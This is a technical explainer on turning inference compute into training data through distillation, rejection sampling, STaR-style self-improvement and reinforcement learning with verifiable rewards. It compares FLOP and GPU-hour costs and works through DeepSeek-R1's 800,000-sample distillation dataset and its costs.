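# Distillation and synthetic reasoning traces: turning inference compute into model capability

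## How sampling becomes training data and how its cost is counted

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of existing writing (pretraining), then adapt it in shorter stages (post-training) so that it can follow instructions or work through mathematics problems. People write some of the text used in post-training, but much of it now comes from other models. A developer takes a model that can already solve some problems, has it attempt many problems many times each, keeps the correct attempts, and trains a second model on them. This practice is called distillation, and the two models are called the teacher and the student. Training a model on its own attempts is usually called self-improvement.

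A reasoning trace is the full text a model generates in reaching an answer, including the intermediate steps. Generating traces is inference, the same kind of computation a company runs to answer its users. So a company with many machines for serving users could, in principle, also use them to produce training data. How far that holds depends on how the hardware is used during generation and during training, and on how much arithmetic each takes.

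### Writing and learning

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. To pick the next token, the computer runs a forward pass, passing the text so far through the model's layers and multiplying by the model's weights at each one. The weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The forward pass produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again, so a trace of 5,000 tokens takes about 5,000 forward passes, one after another.

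*All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that the software stores some intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache, so each new pass only has to process the newest token. The model can read a prompt in one parallel pass because all of the prompt's tokens already exist. It has to write its answer one token at a time, in a slow phase called decoding.

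Training also starts with a forward pass, but the text is already complete, so the computer can process every position at once. At each position, the program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and computes an error, called the loss. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse to compute the gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Finally, a program called the optimizer updates the weights, moving each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

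Only the backward pass and the weight update need a training setup, which takes a lot of memory. The backward pass uses intermediate values from the forward pass, so the hardware must store or recompute them, and the optimizer keeps running statistics for every weight. For a model with 13 billion parameters, *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that training might take 40 GB for the weights, 100 GB for the optimizer and 2.5 TB for the saved intermediate values. Running the same model takes 26 GB for the weights, plus a cache of 6.7 GB for each sequence of 8,192 tokens.

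A frozen model, one whose weights no longer change, needs no gradients or optimizer, so engineers can copy it, compress it, or run it as a separate inference service. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* about the frozen helper models in reinforcement learning. It also applies to a teacher that only writes traces, since its weights don't change either.

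### From problems to a student

*Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) describes the widely used version of the pipeline, which starts from problems with known final answers. The teacher attempts each problem several times, sampling tokens with enough randomness that the attempts differ. A verifier, here a program that compares each final answer with the known one, discards attempts with wrong answers. This process is called rejection sampling, and the share of traces kept is the acceptance rate. The developer then applies supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the student to assign a higher probability to each token of the remaining traces.

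The filter is crude because a trace can pass by reaching the right answer through wrong reasoning. But it takes little compute and needs no human reader, so it works at scale for mathematics and code, though much less well for essays.

A current example is *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for agents that act in the physical world. Its developers first improved a model by reinforcement learning, then had it write four traces for each question in a large pool and kept those whose answers passed the same automatic check. They trained a clean pretrained checkpoint on the kept traces rather than continuing with the model that had written them. They chose this approach because reinforcement learning sharpened the reasoning, but they considered it a compute-intensive way to spread that reasoning over many more questions.

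Expert iteration repeats the cycle, with each round sampling from the model that the last round improved. Meta did something close to this for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), but it picked the best samples with a learned model of human preferences instead of a check for correctness. Meta drew the samples only from its largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned both that model and the smaller ones on them. This was self-improvement for the largest model and distillation for the others.

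Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same kind of verifier but does more with its verdict. The model attempts a problem, an automatic check rewards or fails the attempt, and the weights change accordingly; then the changed model makes the next attempts. In the common variant GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt counts for

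(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

If two attempts out of eight are right, each right one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, whereas rejection sampling learns nothing from failures. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every weight is zero and all the compute used to generate the group is wasted. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) points out that GRPO therefore filters its own data, since it learns only from problems of medium difficulty. This filtering may account for some of the advantage that people credit to reinforcement learning. The paper also cites earlier studies in which plain fine-tuning on filtered samples came close to GRPO, as long as the samples came from the current version of the model.

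That proviso matters for hardware because in RLVR the sampling happens inside the training loop. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, list three consequences: every update makes the old samples stale, the slowest attempt can hold up the whole batch, and the sampling software must assign each token the same probability as the training software does. Rejection sampling from a fixed teacher avoids all three problems because the traces are saved as files, so one data centre can generate them and another can train on them months later.

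### Copying text and copying probabilities

Distillation originally had little to do with text. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small image and speech classifiers to match the probabilities of large ones. Their argument was that a good model's mistakes carry information. An image of a BMW has only a tiny chance of passing for a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of passing for a carrot, and a student that sees both numbers learns something that the bare label "BMW" leaves out. To make the small numbers count, they softened the probabilities with a temperature T,

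q_i = exp(z_i/T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j/T),

where z_i is the network's raw score for class i. A higher T flattens the distribution. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146 when it learned from the labels alone. The smaller network made only 74 when it also had to match the large one's softened probabilities.

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied distillation to machine translation in two ways. In word-level distillation, the student matches the teacher's probabilities at each position of an existing translation. In sequence-level distillation, the teacher translates the training sentences itself, and the student trains on that text as if it were human data. A single output therefore stands in for the teacher's whole distribution over possible sentences. In their German–English experiments, that output carried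 about 1.3% of the teacher's probability on average. The method still worked, and their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality.

Training on reasoning traces descends from the sequence-level method. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, notes that training on text sampled at random from the teacher has, on average, the same objective as matching the teacher's full distribution. Filtering changes this somewhat, because the student then learns how the teacher writes when its answers are correct. The two approaches differ more in the access they require. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), matching probabilities requires access to the teacher's internals, while anyone who can obtain a model's text can train on it. The Chinese company DeepSeek used only text to distill its small models from its reasoning model R1.

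A student trained on a teacher's traces has never seen how to recover from an early mistake. Lu compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions that a novice seldom reaches. On-policy distillation addresses the weakness by having the student write the attempts and the teacher score every token, so it again uses the teacher's probabilities.

### Counting the operations

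Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. In a forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. A backward pass takes twice as many, or 4N, because each layer has to compute one set of derivatives for its weights and another for its inputs, which the preceding layer needs. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives the derivation. Training therefore takes 6N FLOP per token, the rule that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) made standard. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many blocks. For those models, N is the number of active parameters, meaning the ones used to process a given token.

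Two formulas follow.

- Sampling FLOP ≈ 2 × teacher's active parameters × tokens kept ÷ acceptance rate
- Training FLOP ≈ 6 × student's active parameters × tokens kept × passes over the data

A developer who wants one million good traces of 5,000 tokens each needs to keep 5 billion tokens. If a quarter of the traces survive the filter, the teacher must generate 20 billion tokens. A teacher with 30 billion active parameters uses 2 × 30 billion × 20 billion = 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP to do this. Training a student with 7 billion parameters on the kept tokens for two passes takes 6 × 7 billion × 5 billion × 2 = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. In this example, sampling takes nearly three times as much compute as training.

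The ratio depends heavily on the inputs. If a model trains once on its own traces and every trace passes, sampling takes a third as much compute as training, and the two are equal when one trace in three passes. On hard problems, where perhaps one trace in twenty passes, sampling in the example rises to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP while training compute stays the same. The formulas are approximate. They assume that failed traces are as long as good ones, and they ignore the compute used to read prompts and to run attention, the part of the model that relates each token to all the earlier ones. By the textbook's estimate, attention adds less than a tenth to the compute at 5,000 tokens in a large model, but somewhere beyond 60,000 it takes more than the rest of the model combined.

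A smaller teacher model can generate more solutions with the same compute, and Bansal and colleagues tested whether this produces better training data. They could draw three samples from Google's Gemma2-9B with the compute needed for one from Gemma2-27B. At the smaller of their two compute budgets, on a set of competition mathematics problems, the 9B model's samples solved 11% more of the problems and gave 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. They also included 7% more false positives (right answers with wrong reasoning), based on the researchers' own reading of 50 solutions from each model. A separate student model still did about 6% better, in relative terms, when trained on the 9B model's data instead of the 27B model's. A pair of Google's Gemini models gave a similar result at matched prices. However, all of these models date from 2024, and each comparison was between two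 models from the same family with roughly similar ability, so the finding may not hold for problems that the smaller model can hardly solve at all.

Training the teacher is a third use of compute. If the teacher in the example was pretrained on ten trillion tokens, an assumed but ordinary figure, its pretraining took 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1,500 times the sampling. Whether to count this compute depends on why the teacher was built. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted student performance across models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and found that distillation beats ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only while the student's compute budget stays below a threshold that grows with the student's size. A developer who has to build a teacher for a single student does better to train the student directly.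 Their experiments matched probabilities during pretraining and used no reasoning traces, so the thresholds do not carry over to reasoning traces, but the same rule for when to count the teacher's training does.

### Why hours and operations diverge

Developers often report compute use in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one graphics processor occupied for one hour, however busy its circuits are. GPU hours track FLOP fairly well for training but not for decoding.

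Before a chip can compute the next token, it has to fetch the model's weights from memory. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), the chip uses those weights for a single token and then must load them again, while its arithmetic units sit idle. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 moves roughly a hundred times as much data per FLOP when decoding as when reading a prompt. The solution is to generate many traces at once, so that one fetch of the weights serves all of them. One of Google's chips needs about 240 simultaneous traces to keep its arithmetic units busy in most of the model, and even then it must read each trace's cache separately.

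How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a 30-billion-parameter model on sixteen such chips. With 4 traces at a time, each step takes 2.5 milliseconds, so the chips produce about 1,600 tokens a second and use 3% of their arithmetic capacity. With 256 traces, each step takes 21 milliseconds, so they produce about 12,200 tokens a second and use 23%. The FLOP per token are the same in both cases.

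At those speeds, sampling the 20 billion tokens in the earlier example would take roughly 56,000 chip hours in small batches or 7,300 in large ones. Fine-tuning the student would take about 1,500 chip hours if training ran at 40% of the chips' peak speed. Sampling takes 2.9 times as many operations as training, but about 5 times as many chip hours with large batches and 37 times as many with small ones. The textbook's speeds are theoretical best cases for longer contexts than this example needs, so real systems will differ.

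In reinforcement learning, too, sampling takes a larger share of the time than of the arithmetic. By the 2N and 6N rules, a run that trains once on every token it samples uses a quarter of its arithmetic for sampling. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which sampling took from about 70% to over 90% of training-step time, and they measured 49% and 58% in their own shorter workloads. Part of the sampling time is spent waiting for the longest attempts to finish.

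Making traces for later use demands less of the hardware than either chat or reinforcement learning. Ma and Patterson (2026) observe in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that a chat service has to answer within seconds, while offline inference has no such requirement. Nobody is waiting for a training trace, so the operator can make batches as large as memory allows. Memory speed often limits decoding, so a chip with weak arithmetic and fast memory loses much less performance in decoding than in training.

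### Measuring what the student gained

Two scores recur. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at a problem is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is. If a model makes M attempts and c of them are right, the standard estimate of pass@k is

1 − C(M−c, k) ÷ C(M, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 4 right out of 16, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is already 73%. Both bear on cost as well as on quality. When the filter checks only correctness, a teacher's average pass@1 on the training problems is its acceptance rate, and its pass@k is the share of problems that end up with at least one usable trace.

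Most of the scores come from three benchmarks. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest for strong secondary-school students. Each paper has fifteen problems with whole-number answers that a program can check. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a larger collection of competition mathematics. GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists score 65% on it and skilled non-specialists with web access score 34%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Most developers report scores on its hardest 198 questions, known as GPQA Diamond.

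These measures let us ask the same questions of any project that turns sampling into training data. How many tokens did the teacher generate, and how many passed the filter? How many operations and hours did generating them take, compared with the training that used them? How much did the student's scores rise, and would reinforcement learning or more pretraining have raised them as much for the same money? Could machines built for serving users have done the sampling?

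## STaR and models trained on their own correct answers

In self-improvement, a model trains on its own correct attempts. No separate teacher supplies better reasoning than the model can already write, so any improvement has to come from sampling and the answer key. Self-improvement is therefore a good test of whether inference compute can create capability or only copy it.

### The STaR loop

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, described the loop that most later work follows. The name is short for Self-Taught Reasoner. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples. Each round then went like this:

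1. The model read the worked examples and a new question, and wrote a rationale (a short reasoning trace) followed by an answer. It always took the most probable next token, so each question got a single attempt.
2. If the answer was right, the rationale went into the training set.
3. If the answer was wrong, the model tried again with the correct answer marked in its prompt. A rationale that now reached the right answer also went into the training set, but without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided.
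4. The researchers fine-tuned the original GPT-J on this set. They did not continue from the previous round's model, because that risked overfitting.
5. The newly trained model wrote the rationales for the next round, and the loop ran until scores stopped rising.

The hints in step 3 are there because the loop otherwise stalls once the model stops solving new problems.

The loop worked best on addition. Even with worked examples in its prompt, GPT-J got under 1% of two-digit sums right. One round with hints raised this to 32%, and after 16 rounds the model solved 89.5% of sums with one to five digits. A baseline trained on 10,000 sums without written working reached 76.3%. Without hints, the model was generally poor at sums of a given length until it had become good at sums one digit shorter. Learning the shorter sums therefore helped it learn the longer ones, although no stronger model had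 shown it how to do them.

The other two tests used CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| GPT-J, % correct | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt only | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned on answers without reasoning | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

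On CommonsenseQA, the result nearly matched a fine-tuned GPT-3, which scored 73.0% and was about 30 times larger. On GSM8K, the score more than tripled but stayed low. The final GSM8K training set covered only 28.7% of the training problems, and hints accounted for half a percentage point of that coverage. The older and smaller GPT-2 could not get the loop started even on addition. These are 2022 scores from a weak model, but much newer work shows the same dependence on early successes.

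### More samples, then more rounds

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, sampled a hundred solutions per question, where STaR had sampled one. They did this in a single round and called the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on GSM8K's 7,473 human-written solutions, then sampled new solutions from those models. They discarded solutions with wrong answers or faulty calculations and kept one for each distinct list of equations. Training the original models on the human and sampled solutions together raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7% and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 43.0% to 49.1%.

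The 33-billion model did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after), although it had the highest acceptance rate, with about 89 of every 100 attempts correct. Those correct attempts used fewer than three distinct lists of equations per question, while the 7-billion model got only 53 right but used more than five. The researchers concluded that the larger model had largely memorised the human solutions. Extra samples also had diminishing returns. Going from one sample to a hundred raised the 7-billion model's distinct solutions per question only from 1.2 to 5.3. Pooling samples from four models gave nearly 13 and raised the 7-billion model's accuracy to 49.3%.

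Yuan and colleagues also reported how much compute they used. Sampling about 747,000 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model took 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and ten GPU hours. Fine-tuning it on a pooled set took 3.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and nine GPU hours. For a 70-billion-parameter model, sampling needed 40% fewer operations than fine-tuning but nearly four times as many GPU hours (4,500 against 1,200), because decoding leaves much of the GPUs' arithmetic capacity idle. The solutions averaged about 140 tokens by the 2N rule, while today's reasoning models write thousands.

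Sampling and fine-tuning both took far less compute than pretraining. Pretraining the first 7-billion-parameter LLaMA took 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, and pretraining its successor took twice that. After ordinary fine-tuning, the successor scored 41.6% on GSM8K, almost exactly what the first model scored with rejection sampling. At most 4.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of sampling and fine-tuning therefore raised the GSM8K score about as much as 4.2 × 10²² FLOP of extra pretraining, with roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute. But GSM8K tests one narrow skill, whereas pretraining improves many. Yuan and colleagues concluded that better pretraining mattered most.

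*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) combined many samples per problem with several rounds of training, in a method called ReST-EM. In each round, Google's PaLM 2 models generated 32 solutions for each of 7,500 MATH problems and 64 programs for each of 2,342 problems from APPS, a collection of coding exercises. Like STaR, ReST-EM retrained from the original model each round.

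On MATH, the larger model gained 6.3 percentage points in all, scoring 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many samples reached only 40.3%, so resampling from an improved model helped a little. On APPS, nearly all of the gain came in the first round, and the second round made the model worse. Scores on the training problems kept rising linearly, while scores on new problems flattened or fell. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting, especially on APPS, which has fewer problems.

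### Why training on correct samples raises the score

If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, it has an 81% chance (1 − 0.95³²) of solving it at least once in 32 attempts and a 99.4% chance in 100. A hundred attempts yield about five correct traces, and the filter discards the rest, so the training set contains only correct solutions to a problem the model usually gets wrong.

A model that matched this filtered data perfectly would give every correct trace 20 times its former probability, and its pass@1 on that problem would be 100%. Real training falls well short of that, and developers care more about new problems than the ones used in training. But training does push pass@1 towards the original model's pass@k. Singh and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Their fine-tuned model beat the original at every k they tested, usually by the widest margin at k = 1, and it improved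 most on problems that the original had solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

Getting a correct trace takes 1/p attempts on average, where p is the model's success rate on the problem. A 5% success rate means 20 attempts, and 0.01% means 10,000. If p is zero, sampling never produces a correct trace, so the problem adds nothing to the training set.

Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that this procedure approximates policy-gradient learning, the family of reinforcement learning methods to which GRPO belongs. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes trace y, and let R(y) be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward is J = Σ p(y)R(y). Since the gradient of p(y) equals p(y) times the gradient of log p(y),

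∇J = Σ_y p(y) · R(y) · ∇log p(y).

The sum is an average over the model's own samples, so a program can estimate it by sampling some traces, computing ∇log p(y) for each, and multiplying by the reward. Failed traces have a reward of zero and contribute nothing, while each correct trace has a reward of one and contributes ∇log p(y), the direction in which supervised fine-tuning on that trace moves the weights. Fine-tuning on the correct samples is therefore a policy-gradient step with a zero-or-one reward.

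This is exact only for the first step. STaR and ReST-EM take many steps on the same samples, so the model moves away from the version that generated them. Singh and colleagues accepted this mismatch because constant resampling takes a lot of compute for a very large model. Working in rounds also suits serving hardware, since the sampling machines need new weights only once per round.

### Crowding, repetition and lucky answers

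The formula gives more influence to problems the model already solves more often. If the model attempts each problem 32 times, a problem it solves 90% of the time contributes about 29 traces, and one it solves 5% of the time contributes one or two. Singh and colleagues limited this by keeping at most ten solutions per problem, which in this example cuts the imbalance from about 18 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

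Repetition is harder to fix. The 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced many correct solutions, but nearly all were the same. Standard reinforcement learning has a related weakness. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, cite a 2025 study in which the original model, given enough attempts, solved at least as many problems as the trained one. Training had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Narrowing is not inevitable, however, since ReST-EM improved results at every number of attempts (k), at least over the range that Singh and colleagues tested.

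Finally, the filter keeps rationales that reach the right answer by luck. A model that guesses on CommonsenseQA is right one time in five, and its rationale then enters the training set with the good ones. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled at higher temperatures to collect more solutions, the models got worse, and their written working on addition problems gradually stopped making sense. Hints carry the same risk, since a model that has been given the answer can state it after almost any reasoning. Singh and colleagues left hints out of ReST-EM after early experiments in which hints substantially increased the number of right answers with wrong reasoning.

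### Self-distillation in 2026

Surprisingly, a model can improve by training on its own answers even when they aren't checked for correctness. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, had each model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned it on all of its solutions, right or wrong. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-Instruct went from 42.4% to 55.3%. The share of hard problems it solved at least once in five attempts (pass@5) rose from 31.1% to 54.1%, so the training did not reduce the variety of its solutions in a way that hurt performance.

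Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to how models pick tokens. At some points in a program only one token makes sense, and at others several algorithms would work. A low sampling temperature suits the first case and a high one suits the second, but the software uses one temperature throughout. They drew the training samples at a shifted temperature and cut off the least likely tokens. Training on these samples removed unlikely tokens where precision mattered and kept several options available elsewhere. Adjusting the original model's temperature recovered very little of the gain, with scores ranging only from 41.3% to 43.5%. On this account, the model already had the ability, but ordinary sampling didn't make full use of it. Models that already reason at length gained less, between two and five points.

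Correctness still matters when a model is meant to keep improving over several rounds. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a code model trained on its own samples kept improving round after round when those samples had to pass a strict execution test. The gain on new tasks rose roughly in proportion to the share of admitted samples that were actually correct, as that share went from 25% to 100%. Without such a test, the model can do the checking itself, as in *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), but its mistakes then affect which samples are kept.

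Failed attempts can be useful too. In *Self-Distillation Zero*, He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had a model read its own wrong solution and start again, and they kept the new version if it was right. They trained on 6,000 traces that included both the first attempt and the revision. In a second phase, the model wrote fresh attempts, and a frozen copy, given each attempt and its verdict, supplied target probabilities for every token. The table gives average scores over eight mathematics and coding benchmarks, with equal compute for each method.

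| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 41.1 |
| Solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 | 50.0 | 42.4 |
| GRPO | 53.1 | 44.8 |
| Its own correct solutions | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| Its own revised attempts | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| Revised attempts, then the second phase | 60.3 | 51.5 |

Plain rejection sampling slightly beat reinforcement learning here, and both beat imitating a much stronger model. The compute budgets were small, and GRPO can keep improving for a long time, so the ranking might change in a longer run.

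Other methods return to STaR's idea of a hint. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes SDPO, in which the student writes an attempt and a copy of the same model scores every token. The copy's prompt includes extra material, such as a successful solution or an error message. This is on-policy distillation with a better-informed teacher instead of a larger one. In early reports, it outperformed GRPO.

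Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that training a model on traces it wrote with hints can severely reduce its performance in mathematics. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model write two sets of 800 traces that all reached the right answer, one unaided and one with the full solution in the prompt, and fine-tuned the model separately on each. Training on the unaided traces lowered its AIME 2024 score from 54.8% to 51.0%, a drop the researchers considered insignificant. Training on the traces written with the solution in view lowered it to 20.2%.

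The hinted traces were about 2,000 tokens long, against 12,000 for the others, and had very few words like "wait" or "perhaps". A model that is given the solution doesn't need to express doubt or try alternatives. Training on its output teaches the student to write just as confidently without the solution. To test this, Kim and colleagues penalised ten such words during ordinary GRPO training. Traces got shorter and scores fell, though less than under SDPO, so the missing words seem to explain part of the drop in scores. STaR may have avoided the problem only because GPT-J's rationales were already just a few lines long.

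In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) then re-examined SDPO's coding results. The original evaluation had used the same programming problems for training and testing, with only some of the test cases held back. They instead trained three models on half of the problems and tested them on the other half. On the new problems, GRPO raised the models' scores by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points, while SDPO lowered them by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9. SDPO also produced fewer distinct programs per training problem. When they trained a model on one science subject at a time, SDPO cut its average accuracy on other subjects and tool use by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

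They also give a reason to have expected better results. For a single problem with a zero-or-one reward, they prove that policy gradients, fine-tuning on an ideal teacher's samples and on-policy distillation from that teacher all move the weights in the same direction. The ideal teacher is the student itself with every correct trace made more likely by the same factor. A copy of the student that has read the solution is a poor substitute for this teacher. Adhinarta and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between updates and the direction that would raise reward on new coding problems, where 1 means the same direction and a negative value means pointing away. For Qwen3-8B, GRPO scored +0.12 and SDPO −0.17. SDPO's updates were far less noisy from run to run, but they consistently pointed away from higher reward.

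### Problems the model never solves

Filtering, reweighting and GRPO all need at least one successful attempt at a problem. Whether a problem counts as "never solved" depends on the number of attempts. A problem with a 5% success rate fails eight times in a row in 66% of cases, so a typical group of eight attempts usually provides no training signal for it. Yet *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) puts the chance of solving it within 256 attempts at 99.9998%. Raising that problem's success rate therefore improves pass@1 but leaves pass@256 essentially unchanged. To expand the set of problems a model can solve, training has to improve its success rate on problems it appears unable to solve.

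Zhu and Han gave Qwen3-1.7B 64 attempts at each of 2,000 competition problems, and it failed every attempt on 147. They then ran GRPO on the whole set for 1,200 steps. The chance of solving one of the 147 within eight attempts rose to about 24% in the first few hundred steps and stayed there. Training on solvable problems had helped with some similar but harder ones, as it did with STaR's longer sums, but at the end the model still failed all eight attempts on more than three quarters of the 147. *POPE* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which training sharpens the model on easy problems but stalls on hard ones. When a model does start solving a hard problem, it tends to do so suddenly. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) notes that the reward stays at exactly zero until then, so it can't show which problems are close to being solved.

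More elaborate algorithms don't necessarily help when the starting model never solves a task. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four methods on such a task, and none of them ever earned a reward. All four succeeded on a version that the model initially solved about 20% of the time.

One remedy is to use a teacher. Zhu and Han showed their model the opening steps of solutions by the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. Seeing the first quarter of a solution raised the model's chance of success within eight attempts from 2.2% to 34%. They then trained it on 128 of the unsolved problems, withdrawing the help as it improved. The trained model averaged 47.3% across nine benchmarks, compared with 44.3% after GRPO on all 2,000 problems and 36.8% before any training. The student wrote its own complete solutions throughout instead of copying the teacher's text, but the method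 still required a teacher that could already solve the problems.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model, without a teacher, to solve programming problems it could not solve at all before. Ordinary GRPO failed when only programs that passed every test earned a reward, because the model never wrote one. Partial credit for each test passed provided a training signal, but progress soon levelled off, with under 0.01% of programs passing every test. The successful method used partial credit as a warm-up, then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, but by the end, pass@k was nearly 100 percentage points above the starting model's. Training used only the model's own samples and tests that could distinguish nearly working programs from ones that were far from working.

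## DeepSeek-R1 and its six distilled models

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a large reasoning model that had learned mostly from its own attempts, and six smaller models trained only on sampled text. A model that learns only from its own attempts needs a great many of them. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the size of the sampled dataset, the GPU hours it took to make, and a direct comparison with reinforcement learning. From these figures, a reader can mostly work out how much compute the sampling used and how much capability it added.

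### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO to V3-Base, a pretrained mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. It did not first fine-tune the model on worked solutions. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in mathematics, coding, science and logic, and simple rules rewarded correct answers in the right format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers, and pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

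R1-Zero was hard to read and occasionally mixed English with Chinese in a single trace. DeepSeek therefore went back to V3-Base and built R1 in four stages:

1. R1-Zero wrote several traces for each of a few thousand questions. DeepSeek kept the correct and readable ones, and people and its chat model V3 rewrote them in a more conversational style. Fine-tuning V3-Base on this "cold-start" data gave a model that scored 59.0% on AIME 2024.
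2. A first stage of reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language, raised the score to 74.0%.
3. The model from stage 2 wrote a much larger set of traces. DeepSeek kept the correct ones, added samples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base again on the whole set. This model scored 78.1%.
4. A second stage of reinforcement learning, 1,700 steps long, added rewards from learned models of human preference. The result was R1, at 79.8%.

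Before training any small models, DeepSeek twice used sampled text to transfer ability from one version of its large model to another. The first transfer, with only a few thousand examples, lost much of the ability (accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 77.9% to 59.0%), while the second, with several hundred thousand, lost none. After the second, V3-Base scored four points higher on AIME than the model whose traces it had learned from, but AIME 2024 had only thirty problems, and the two models scored about the same on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench.

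R1's readable style may have reduced its accuracy on some benchmarks. R1-Zero scored higher than the finished R1 on GPQA Diamond (75.8% to 71.5%) and on a Chinese national mathematics contest (88.1% to 78.8%).

### The 800,000 samples

The six small models were trained on the dataset used in stage 3, so the reasoning traces they learned from came from the stage 2 model rather than the finished R1. The stage 2 model scored 74.0% on AIME.

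| Type of sample | Samples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | 100% |

The roughly 800,000 samples contain 4.3 billion tokens. About 600,000 of them are reasoning traces. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones. It checked most answers with rules and used V3 to compare the rest with reference answers. It also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. The other 200,000 or so samples cover non-reasoning tasks, and some of them came from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3.

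Guo and colleagues do not give the number of attempts per question, so the acceptance rate can only be roughly estimated from the teacher's test scores. The teacher solved 74% of AIME 2024 problems and 63.5% of LiveCodeBench problems in a single attempt. If the training questions were about as hard, well over half of its attempts were correct, and the readability rules then removed some of the correct ones.

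### What DeepSeek spent

DeepSeek reports its compute use in hours on the H800, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | 69% |
| Making the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 | 3% |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | 28% |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 | 100% |

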